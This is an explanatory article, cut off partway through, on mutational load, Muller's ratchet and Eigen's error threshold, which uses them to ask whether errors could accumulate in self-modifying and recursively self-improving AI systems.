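# Mutational load, the error threshold and the limits of error-prone self-modification

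## Copying, mutation and self-modification

Mutational load and the error threshold are concepts from evolutionary biology that describe the harm done by imperfect copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a population in which mutations keep arising is always somewhat less fit than its best members. Biologists call this shortfall its mutational load. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors also limit how much hereditary information a population can keep. Above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, natural selection can no longer keep the best sequence from being lost among its own faulty copies.

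AI systems that modify themselves raise a similar question. Can harmful changes build up faster than they are removed, and if so, does that limit how far a system can improve itself? In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) likened undetected bugs in such software to the mutations that accumulate in living things.

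### A short sequence and its copies

RNA is a chemical relative of DNA, and many viruses store their hereditary information in it. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of units, written as A, C, G and U. Suppose that a molecule with the sequence GACUUGCAAC, in a solution that contains loose units and everything else needed for copying, produces more molecules like itself. (Real RNA copying uses a complementary strand as an intermediate step, but that makes no difference here.) The molecule is then a replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself that can make further copies. Viruses and computer worms are also replicators. A replicator's genome is its whole hereditary sequence, which in this example is ten letters long.

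Now suppose that copying errors occur at random, on average once in every hundred letters. A copy that reads GACUUGCGAC has a mutation, a change in the hereditary sequence, at its eighth letter. The chance that all ten letters are copied correctly is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so roughly one copy in ten has at least one wrong letter. Each of the ten letters can be replaced by any of three others, so thirty different sequences differ from the original by one letter.

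Suppose one of those thirty variants copies itself. It too can change by a single letter in thirty ways. Twenty-seven of these changes replace a correct letter with a wrong one, two replace the wrong letter with another wrong one, and one restores the original sequence. Random errors therefore lead away from a given sequence much more often than back to it.

If nothing else happened, the original would gradually be lost. In this example, a lineage (a line of versions, each made from the one before) has about a 37 per cent chance of being error-free after ten rounds of copying, and less than a 1 per cent chance after fifty.

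A difference in fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, can stop the decay. Suppose the original leaves two surviving copies on average and every variant only one, and that in each round of copying, or generation, the new molecules replace the old. Selection is the resulting shift in the population towards sequences of higher fitness. It needs no one to carry it out, because sequences that leave more copies make up more of the next generation. In a population that starts with only originals, the original's share falls to 90 per cent after one generation, 86 after two and 84 after three, and it levels off at about 81, where copying errors raise the share of faulty sequences as fast as selection lowers it.

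So in this example harm does not build up indefinitely. About a fifth of the population is faulty in every generation, but the original survives. This result depends on the numbers chosen: with a longer sequence, sloppier copying or a milder penalty for errors, more of the population is faulty, and the original can be lost altogether. The only source of improvement in this scheme is the occasional mutation that raises fitness, which selection then spreads through the population by the same process.

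### Systems that change themselves

A large language model such as Claude consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers surround the model with ordinary program code, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies instructions, gives access to tools and feeds the tools' results back to the model. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that can open files, run programs and work through a long task step by step.

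Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights, tools or training, or to those of its successor, whether or not the change helps. Yampolskiy notes that some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing the underlying algorithm. Other programs improve themselves but soon run out of gains. His example is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, which its user applies to its own source code. It might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

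Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each improved version makes the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. Earlier, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann held that there is a critical size for automata that build other automata, below which the process degenerates and above which, given the right arrangement, each automaton can produce others more complex than itself.

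Writers disagree about how broadly to apply the term. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even to cases where people still do almost all the work and the gains quickly die out. Yampolskiy reserved it for systems that get better at improving themselves, a standard that no deployed system has convincingly met, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, so a growing share of AI work is not enough by itself.

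Harm can build up when a flaw in one version affects the next, which can happen in two ways. The next version may inherit the flaw, as the copy of a mutant contains the mutation, or the flawed version may build its successor poorly, introducing new flaws. The broad definition includes cases where neither happens much, because people write and check nearly everything. The narrower definitions pick out cases where an early mistake could affect many later versions.

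### Who changes what

The most literal case of self-modification is an agent that rewrites its own program. An agent that can edit a software project's files can also edit its own scaffold, while its model's weights stay fixed. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the agent usually changes its code in response to the record of one task, often a recent failure. The paper proposes comparing evidence across several tasks and lineages instead.

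Agents that modify themselves can make large gains. The Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-edited agents, so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make further changes.

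Such agents face a limit unrelated to accumulated error. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that changes to the scaffold help only as far as the fixed model allows. It also points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss this kind of self-modification.

A model can also help to train its successor, and then the weights do change. Forethought lists several ways this could happen. A model might develop methods for fine-tuning its own weights, in which case the successor starts as an exact copy and changes through further training. Or it might improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a very large body of data. A model pretrained from scratch starts from random weights, so none of its weights are copied from the old model. It inherits the training code, the data and the methods.

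Anthropic, which develops Claude, measures one of the skills involved each time it releases a model. *When AI builds itself* describes the test. Staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, staff had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and a model that trains its successor unaided would have to choose both.

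Most AI development is messier. A research organisation improves its models with help from the models themselves, people, automated tests and large computing facilities. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this whole system as the thing that improves. In its mathematical model, better AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI after a delay. Many people can take part without weakening the loop much, provided the organisation evaluates and adopts the AI's contributions efficiently. The delay varies a good deal. Forethought calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time, by analogy with population growth, and expects it to be months or even years for many AI research loops. An agent can revise its own scaffold much faster.

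Yampolskiy classed such mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement and doubted that they count as self-improvement, since the scientists stay as they are. This objection was stronger in 2015, when people wrote the code with help from software. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. People there still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and that part of the system does not improve when the model does.

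As of late 2026, agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and models help research organisations train successor models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), puts progress at the company at about twice its earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. No AI system yet produces its successors with little human direction. Leading laboratories call this near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers it uncertain because current systems still struggle with long and complex tasks.

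### What would correspond to what

Applying Eigen's result to any of these cases requires specifying what corresponds to the genome, the mutation and the other elements of his model. The table lists the natural candidates and marks the pairings that are open to doubt.

| In biology | In an AI lineage | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Program code | Close |
| Genome | Weights of a model | Doubtful |
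| Mutation | An edit to the code, or a round of training | Doubtful |
| Fitness | The true quality that a test tries to measure | Doubtful |
| Selection | Testing, and rejection of versions that do badly | Doubtful |
| Population | Candidate versions that exist side by side | Doubtful |
| Generation | One round of making and testing a new version | Close |

Some stretches of DNA are almost identical across related species, and Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving program would likewise need parts that stay the same in every version, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes. He also questions the word "self", because enough rewriting may leave little or none of the original code, in which case the code cannot be what makes the latest version the same system as the first. The term "lineage" avoids this problem, since it requires only that each version comes from the one before.

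A copying error is an unintended difference between a copy and its original, such as the wrong letter in GACUUGCGAC. A design error is a change that a system carries out exactly as intended but that makes the system worse. For example, an agent might try to save time by editing its program to read only the first thousand lines of any file. Every character of the edit is what the agent intended, but the agent now overlooks any bug further down. Comparing the new program with the old one would reveal the edit, but not that it was a mistake.

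## Mutational load: the cost of mostly harmful mutations

In the example of the molecule GACUUGCAAC, every copying error halved the number of surviving copies. Real mutations vary much more in their effects: some are lethal, others are harmful, many are neutral and a few are beneficial. How much mutation harms a population depends on how often the harmful ones arise, so biologists have measured the share of mutations in each category, known as the distribution of mutational effects.

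### How often mutations do harm

The most direct method is to make mutations one at a time and test each. *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus* (Visher, Whitefield and colleagues, 2016) credits the first such study to Sanjuán, Moya and Elena, who in 2004 tested 48 random single-letter changes in vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus of livestock. About 40 per cent of the changes were lethal, and more than 90 per cent reduced the virus's ability to multiply.

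Visher and colleagues did the same for influenza A. They built 128 viruses with one changed letter each, 95 of them with changes at random places across the whole genome and 33 with extra changes in the genes for two surface proteins. They counted a mutation as lethal only after three separate attempts to grow the virus had failed. The surviving mutants then competed against the ordinary virus in human lung cells. Of the 128 mutations, 38 were lethal and 35 cut fitness by more than 15 per cent. Another 47 made little or no difference, and seven looked slightly beneficial, though many of the small differences were within the error of measurement. (One mutant could not be measured.)

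Viruses that infect bacteria are about as fragile. Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán (2009), in *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, found that 20 per cent of random mutations were lethal in one such virus and 29 per cent in another. They estimated that roughly half of all mutations were harmful but not lethal, and that between 14 and 28 per cent were neutral. They attributed this sensitivity to small genomes, in which nearly every letter belongs to a gene and few parts have a backup.

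Cells tolerate mutation better. In a mutation-accumulation experiment, researchers repeatedly restart each population from one or a few individuals picked at random. This weakens selection, so harmful mutations build up almost as freely as neutral ones. In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) used microscopy to measure the growth of 70 yeast strains whose ancestors had accumulated mutations in this way for 2,000 generations. They found that 56 per cent of the strains grew measurably more slowly than the original and 4 per cent grew faster.

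Each strain had about four single-letter substitutions, plus other mutations that are harder to detect, so the effect of any one substitution had to be estimated with a statistical model. In the best fit, 39 per cent of substitutions were harmful, 3 per cent were beneficial, and 58 per cent had effects too small to matter in a wild yeast population. These percentages are very uncertain because most of the estimated effects are close to zero, and the data can hardly distinguish a tiny effect from none. *Antibiotic-Induced Mutagenesis* describes an experiment that followed about 20,000 mutations as they arose in single cells of the bacterium *E. coli*. Most had little or no effect on growth, and only 1 per cent were lethal.

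Most mutations are harmful in small viruses, but not in life in general. It is more widely true that most mutations that have an effect are harmful. In the yeast estimate, harmful substitutions outnumber beneficial ones by 13 to 1, although neutral ones outnumber both together. Deep mutational scans test very large numbers of variants of a gene in one experiment. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) similarly concludes from such scans that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and few are beneficial. The proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial mutations also change with the environment. Biologists still disagree about synonymous mutations, which alter a gene without altering its protein. A yeast experiment found many of them harmful, but critics questioned its methods, and a large experiment on human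 cells found that they rarely matter.

Thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, is a partial exception. *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* reports that beneficial mutations were much more frequent in field trials than biologists had expected from earlier work on mutation. An earlier study that used a higher dose of the same mutagen found only harmful effects.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained why most new mutations are harmful in a 1937 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). A mutation that arises at any appreciable rate must have arisen many times before. If it raised fitness, it would already have spread, so the mutations that still appear as new are mostly ones that selection has eliminated before.

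A recent experiment fits this reasoning. Ordinary *E. coli* produces some kinds of DNA letter change more often than others. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) disabled various repair genes to shift that bias, then measured the fitness effects of about 100 single mutations in each strain. Beneficial mutations were most common in strains that mainly produced the normally rare kinds of change, and up to ten times less common in strains that exaggerated the usual bias. Selection seems to have used up most of the beneficial mutations among the kinds that arise often.

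### Haldane's result

Haldane's paper also showed what a steady supply of harmful mutations costs a population. Take one gene in an organism with a single copy of each gene. In every generation, mutation turns a small fraction u of the good copies into a harmful version that lowers its carrier's fitness by a fraction s. Let q be the share of the population with the harmful version. Mutation adds about u to this share each generation and selection removes about sq, so the share stops changing when

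sq = u, or q = u/s.

The population's average loss of fitness is the share of carriers times the harm each one suffers:

q × s = (u/s) × s = u.

The harm s cancels out. The loss depends only on how often the mutation happens.

Flies and people have two copies of each gene, and either can mutate, so the loss is about 2u if a single harmful copy is enough to lower fitness. Haldane also worked out cases in which the loss is smaller. For a fully recessive mutation, which does harm only when both copies have it, the loss is about u because each death removes two harmful copies. In an inbred population, more individuals have two harmful copies, so the loss lies between u and 2u. For a mutation on the X chromosome, the loss is about 1.5u because males have only one X.

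A genome has many genes. Those special cases aside, if each gene does its damage independently, the average fitness of the population, relative to a genotype with no harmful mutations, is the product of (1 - u) over all the genes, with 2u in place of u where there are two copies. Each rate is tiny, so the product is very close to e^(-U), where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. The mutational load is therefore

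1 - e^(-U).

For replicators that copy themselves without sex, a shorter argument needs no assumption about how the harms combine. If new mutations arise independently, the chance that an offspring has no new harmful ones is e^(-U). Individuals with no harmful mutations can come only from error-free copying of others like them, because mutations that restore the original sequence are rare enough to ignore. If each of these individuals leaves W offspring, on average W × e^(-U) of them are also free of harmful mutations. When the mutation-free share of the population is steady, this number equals the average number of offspring in the whole population, so average fitness is W × e^(-U), however harmful each mutation is.

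The ten-letter molecule shows this at work. The original leaves two copies, of which a fraction 0.904 are correct, so the population's average must settle at 2 × 0.904, or 1.81. It does: with 81 per cent originals leaving two copies and 19 per cent variants leaving one, the average is 1.81. Now make the errors milder, so that each variant leaves 1.5 copies instead of one. The originals fall to about 62 per cent of the population, yet the average is still 1.81. (With variants that leave 1.9 copies, the originals disappear altogether, which is the error threshold at work.)

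The load rises quickly with U. The last column of the table shows how many offspring each adult must produce for one to survive and reproduce, if the whole load takes the form of early death.

| U | Average fitness | Load | Offspring per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 63.2% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 86.5% | 7.4 |

The load varies widely among real organisms. The yeast lines gained about eight substitutions per two-copy genome in 2,000 generations. If 39 per cent of these were harmful, U for substitutions alone was about 0.0016 and the load was well under 1 per cent. Influenza has about 13,000 letters and miscopies roughly two in every 100,000 per cell infected, or about 0.26 mutations per genome. If a little over half of these do real harm, as in the experiment on 128 mutants, U is about 0.15 and the load is 14 per cent. Haldane estimated the loss for fruit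 flies at about 4 per cent, using the known rates of lethal mutation and an allowance for milder ones. He suggested that a species has to bear this loss to be able to evolve.

### Why mild mutations cost as much as severe ones

A mutation that lowers its carrier's fitness by a thousandth reduces the population's average fitness as much as a lethal one that arises equally often, because the milder mutation stays in the population longer. Suppose two mutations each arise once in every 100,000 births. One halves fitness, and selection removes it after about two generations on average, so at any time 2 individuals in 100,000 have it. The other lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent and lasts about 1,000 generations, so 1,000 in 100,000 have it. In both cases, the total loss per 100,000 individuals equals the fitness of one individual.

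The cancellation holds only when the harm is large compared with the mutation rate. Otherwise the mutation becomes common and the approximation fails. The population must also be large enough for selection to work reliably.

Milder mutations spread the load over more individuals. If each harmful mutation multiplies fitness by (1 - s), the average individual has U/s of them, because at that number selection removes U per generation, as many as arise. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.5, most individuals have none. With s = 0.01, the average is ten, and nearly everyone has some.

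### The human load puzzle

Each person is born with about 70 new mutations. Most fall in stretches of DNA where they probably do nothing, but the geneticist Peter Keightley estimated that 2.2 of them are harmful. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies Haldane's formula to this estimate. Average fitness would be e^(-2.2), or about 0.11, so 89 per cent of offspring would have to die without reproducing. Each adult would need about nine offspring for one to survive, or about 18 for each woman. Women have never averaged that many children, yet the human population has grown.

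Other estimates of U differ a good deal. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* gives about 0.35 for functionally important sites alone, which implies a load of only 0.3. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* treats values from 2 to 10 as realistic. At U = 10, the same arithmetic would require about 44,000 children per woman, so it must be turning load into deaths incorrectly.

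One mistake is that the formula compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person exists. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, then U = 2.2 implies an average of 220 harmful mutations per person, and most people would be within 15 of that number. Someone with 44 fewer than average, which is roughly one person in a thousand, would be only about 1.6 times as fit as the average person. For selection to keep the load steady, people with fewer mutations must do somewhat better than people with more, but they need not do nine times better than average.

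When selection acts on relative fitness, mutations affect which individuals survive and reproduce, but not how many. If a territory can feed 1,000 adults and 3,000 children are born, about 2,000 will die before adulthood or fail to find a place, whatever their genes. Haldane noted that a species' average fitness must stay very close to one surviving offspring per parent over the long run, since at 1.01 the population would multiply more than 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations. Even a population without harmful mutations would grow only until food shortages brought its average fitness back to one. *The disparity mutagenesis model* describes simulations by Lesecque and colleagues in which people competing in this way avoided extinction even with 10 to 100 new harmful mutations per person per generation.

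The other main resolution is that mutations may do more harm in combination than separately, which geneticists call synergistic epistasis. Deaths then fall mostly on individuals with many mutations, so each death removes more mutations. Imagine a sexual population whose members carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 10. If only the 12 per cent with the most mutations died, the average among the survivors would be lower by about 2.2, enough to offset a U of 2.2. No real species has such a sharp cut-off, but a milder version would also reduce the number of deaths.

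This reduction in load depends on sex, which shuffles mutations and keeps producing some individuals with unusually many and others with unusually few. In an asexual population, the argument from error-free copies applies however the harms combine, so the load relative to the error-free class remains 1 - e^(-U). Mutations also don't always compound. In RNA viruses, according to Domingo-Calap and colleagues, each further mutation tends to do less harm than the last.

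Beneficial mutations can also make up for some of the damage. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation* simulated a population with human rates of recombination and U between 2 and 10. Many slightly harmful mutations spread through the whole population, but a smaller number of beneficial mutations with larger effects offset them, and the population persisted. However, it adapted to a changing environment 13 to 55 per cent more slowly, because much of the improvement only cancelled out damage.

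### Muller's ratchet

Haldane's result assumes a population so large that chance does not matter. In a finite population without sex, chance can make the damage permanent. Sort the members of such a population into classes by their number of harmful mutations: none, one, two and so on. If every mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s, the expected number of individuals in the class with the fewest mutations, the least-loaded class, is

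N e^(-U/s),

where N is the size of the population.

In a population of a million individuals with U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, U/s is 10 and e^(-10) is about 0.000045, so the least-loaded class has about 45 members. About 450 individuals have one mutation and about 125,000 have ten. The 45 are the fittest members of the population, but there are so few of them that in some generation, by chance, all of them will die childless or leave only mutated offspring.

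When that happens, the best remaining individuals have one harmful mutation, and their descendants will almost never lose it, because mutations so rarely undo earlier ones. The whole distribution shifts by one mutation, the new least-loaded class shrinks to about 45, and the process starts again. This effect is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist H. J. Muller and a wheel that can turn only one way. Biologists call each loss of the least-loaded class a click. According to *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects in hybridogenetic populations*, a harmful mutation usually becomes fixed, or present in every member of the population, soon after each click.

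The ratchet is a greater danger when mutations are mild. If s is 0.1 in the same example, the least-loaded class has about 368,000 members, too many to lose by chance. If s is 0.005, the expected number is 0.002, so the class does not persist. Very mild mutations make the ratchet turn more often, but each turn does less damage.

Population size matters just as much. In the simulations of *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects*, with U = 0.3, harmful mutations often became fixed in populations of 200 but only occasionally in populations of 2,000. When mutations did more harm in combination, the ratchet nearly stopped after a certain number of clicks, because each extra mutation by then reduced fitness so much that the class with the fewest mutations had become large again.

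Sex can reverse the ratchet as long as no mutation has become fixed. If one GACUUGCAAC molecule has an error at the third letter and another has one at the eighth, a molecule that takes its first five letters from the second parent and its last five from the first has neither error. This exchange of segments between parents is called recombination, and a small amount can have a large effect. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* modelled 1,000 plants that make most of their seeds without sex, with U a little above 1. Without recombination, the ratchet clicked once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and on how harmful the mutations were. At a recombination rate of 6 per cent, one generation was enough to restore the least-loaded class.

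According to *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, several experiments have shown the ratchet at work, and biologists also use it to explain the decay of the Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine. Harmful mutations accumulate fastest when the population repeatedly shrinks to a single individual. Domingo-Calap and colleagues did this with six bacterial viruses, repeatedly restarting each line from one randomly chosen plaque (a spot of dead bacteria that a single virus and its descendants leave on a plate) and adding a chemical that causes mutations. After about 17 mutations, fitness had fallen to about 30 per cent of its original value. The chemical sped up the decline, so the experiment gives little indication of how fast it would happen in nature.

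### Mutational meltdown

The ratchet can turn for some time without shrinking the population. If a healthy individual could leave two surviving offspring given enough room, and each fixed mutation lowers that number by 1 per cent, the average stays above one for about the first 70 mutations. Until then, more offspring compete than there are places, so the population keeps its size, but afterwards it shrinks. A smaller population has fewer individuals in its least-loaded class, so the ratchet turns faster and the population shrinks further. Biologists call this feedback mutational meltdown, and it ends in extinction.

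Meltdown also shows the limit of the relative-fitness answer to the human puzzle. Competition can remove harmful mutations without shrinking the population only while parents produce more offspring than the environment can support.

Asexual vertebrates are rare, and the known lineages seem to be young, as meltdown would predict. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* points to a second handicap that would have the same effect. Without recombination, beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant. The lineages' age alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

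### The drift barrier

Sex stops the ratchet, but it does not rid a small population of every harmful mutation. In any finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so the share that has a given mutation changes randomly from generation to generation, which is called genetic drift. Selection consistently acts against a harmful mutation, but if the mutation's effect is small enough, drift outweighs selection. The effect size below which this happens, called the drift barrier, is roughly 1/N. Strictly, N here is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals.

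A formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows how sharp the change is. In an effective population of 10,000 with one copy of each gene, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001 per cent is about 90 per cent as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. A mutation that lowers it by 0.1 per cent is more than 20 million times less likely to do so than a neutral one. Slightly beneficial mutations face the same problem, since drift usually eliminates them before selection can spread them. (Noise in benchmark scores might have a similar effect on the choice between versions of an AI system.)

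The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch used the drift barrier to explain why mutation rates are as high as they are. If most mutations with an effect are harmful, selection should favour ever more accurate copying, and in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why it had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that in a sexual species, the disadvantage of a mutator allele (a gene variant that raises the mutation rate) is about equal to the harm from the extra mutations it causes in a single generation. Recombination soon separates the allele from most of the harmful mutations it caused earlier.

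Suppose a mutator adds one harmful mutation per hundred offspring, and each such mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent. The mutator's disadvantage is 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in 10,000. In an effective population of a million, this disadvantage is a hundred times the drift barrier, and selection removes the mutator. In a population of 1,000, it is a tenth of the barrier, so the mutator can spread by chance. Selection therefore improves accuracy until the next improvement would be too small for it to favour reliably. As a result, large populations should end up with lower mutation rates than small ones.

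Comparisons between species support the prediction. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates span about three orders of magnitude across living things and fall as effective population size rises. In some of the study's laboratory populations, the researchers had deleted one of the cell's repair systems, and lower mutation rates soon evolved through other changes. The paper interprets this as a sign of considerable spare capacity for accuracy, which counts against Sturtevant's guess that organisms may be unable to copy any more accurately.

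The evidence is weaker among closely related species. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds it unclear whether the theory explains differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary much less. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* argues that the length of a species' reproductive life also affects its mutation rate.

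Proofreading and repair also take time and energy, so selection might stop favouring more accurate copying well before accuracy reaches the drift barrier. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* describes a strain of *E. coli* in which greater accuracy may be a disadvantage. The strain lacks the gene *nudJ* and has a lower mutation rate than normal, but under crowded conditions it cannot reach the usual population density.

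## Eigen's error threshold

The original ten-letter molecule survived when each variant left 1.5 copies but disappeared when each left 1.9. Haldane's formula for the load can't predict this difference because it applies only while the best genotype survives. Eigen found the condition for its survival when he asked how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved hereditary information before there were cells.

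### The longest sequence that selection can keep

Take a sequence of L letters, and suppose that each letter has a probability μ of coming out wrong in the copy, whatever happens to the others. The probability that the whole copy is correct is

Q = (1 - μ)^L.

Suppose also that this sequence is the fittest in the population, which biologists call the master sequence, and that it makes σ copies for every one that any other sequence makes. Only σQ of those copies are masters. If σQ is greater than 1, a rare master becomes more common. If σQ is less than 1, the master still makes more copies than any other sequence, but so many are faulty that its share shrinks in every generation.

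The master therefore persists only if (1 - μ)^L is greater than 1/σ. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives -L × ln(1 - μ) < ln(σ). When μ is small, ln(1 - μ) is very close to -μ, so the condition becomes

L < ln(σ)/μ.

With σ = 10, selection can keep sequences of up to about 230 letters if the error rate is one in a hundred letters (μ = 0.01), and up to about 23,000 if it is one in ten thousand (μ = 0.0001). The limit on length is equivalent to μL < ln(σ), where μL is the average number of errors per copy. In both examples, that average must stay below about 2.3.

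Accuracy affects the limit much more than the master's advantage does, because σ enters only through its logarithm.

| Master's advantage σ | Longest sequence at μ = 0.01 | Longest sequence at μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 950 |
| 2 | 69 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 230 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 138,000 |

At μ = 0.01, every 69 extra letters halve the share of perfect copies, so doubling σ raises the limit by only 69 letters. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold raises the limit from 230 letters to 23,000. Raising σ alone would achieve this only if the master reproduced 10^100 times as fast as its rivals.

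*Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* reports that self-copying computer programs also evolved small genomes at high mutation rates. These genomes packed several functions into the same few sites, so each harmful mutation did more damage, which strengthened selection for short genomes.

### The mutant cloud

As long as σQ is above 1, the master's share of the population settles at

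(σQ - 1)/(σ - 1).

With σ = 10 and μ = 0.01, the master sequence makes up 30 per cent of the population at a length of 100 letters, 4 per cent at 200, 1 per cent at 220 and zero at 230. The master thus becomes rare well before it disappears. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) compare the approach to the threshold to a walk from mountains down to a plain, in which the ground falls gradually until no trace of the mountains remains.

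At 200 letters, 96 per cent of the population are mutants, but the average member has only about eight wrong letters, because selection keeps replacing old mutants with new ones copied from the master. The most common letter at each position still matches the master. At 220 letters, the average member has roughly 25 wrong letters. Past the threshold, selection no longer keeps the population near the master. Its members drift through the enormous number of other possible sequences until they resemble the master no more than random strings do.

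Eigen and the chemist Peter Schuster called such a cloud of related mutants a quasispecies. Some authors use the word for any balance between mutation and selection, and others use it only when the master is rare. In that case the cloud competes as a whole, because a fast-copying sequence gains little if nearly all its copies are defective.

Virologists adopted the idea because RNA virus populations are so varied. An early study of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, found many different sequences in one population, scattered around an average that stayed about the same over time. Another experiment started from a single unusually fit specimen of the bacterial virus φ6. As its descendants multiplied under unchanged conditions, their fitness fell back to that of the culture it came from, as expected if it had been a rare member of a cloud of mutants. But Bull and colleagues point out that few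 studies have shown that a virus's variation comes from the balance between mutation and selection. The variation may instead arise because different host tissues favour different variants.

### Eigen's paradox

The first replicators lacked the large protein enzymes that help modern cells copy DNA accurately. If they copied one letter in a hundred wrongly, and σ was between 2 and 10, the formula gives a maximum genome length between 69 and 230 letters. Encoding a protein of 300 amino acids takes 900 letters, three for each amino acid. So accurate copying needs enzymes, the enzymes need a long genome, and a long genome needs accurate copying. This circle is known as Eigen's paradox.

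One way around the limit is to divide the information among several molecules, each short enough to stay below it. Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to copy the next. However, a mutant can be copied with this help without helping to copy the next molecule. Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith put the molecules in compartments that grow and divide. Compartments that happen to receive a good mixture grow faster, so selection among compartments can restrain a molecule that crowds out the others.

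Alternatively, the limit may have been looser than it first seemed. In 2005, Ádám Kun, Mauro Santos and Szathmáry studied real ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do. Because many changes to a ribozyme's sequence leave it working, they estimated that a genome of 7,000 to 8,000 letters could survive an error rate of one letter in a thousand. That is long enough to encode simple error correction.

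Experiments with ribozymes that copy RNA have since come closer to testing the paradox directly. Nikolaos Papastavrou, David Horning and Gerald Joyce (2024) used two versions of such a ribozyme to copy a small RNA that cuts other RNA, and after each round they selected the copies that could still cut. The population copied by the less accurate version soon drifted towards random sequences and lost its function, while the one copied by the more accurate version kept its function and evolved variants that were easier to copy. Selection was the same in both lines and only the accuracy of copying differed, so the result is close to what Eigen described.

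In 2026 Edoardo Gianni and colleagues described QT45, a much smaller copying ribozyme with only 45 letters. It can make its own complementary strand with 94.1 per cent accuracy per letter, so about 6.5 per cent of the strands are perfect. The short length makes the paradox less severe but doesn't remove it, because by Eigen's formula a master sequence of this length would still need an advantage of more than 15-fold to persist.

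### Proofreading

Living things escaped the limit by correcting errors. In yeast, as in most cells, this happens in two stages. The first is proofreading. The enzyme that copies DNA adds one letter at a time, and a wrong letter fits badly against the letter opposite. The poor fit delays the enzyme, which gives another part of it time to cut the letter off before the enzyme tries again. The second stage, mismatch repair, comes after copying. Other proteins find mismatched pairs that proofreading missed and remove a stretch of the new strand, which the cell then fills in again.

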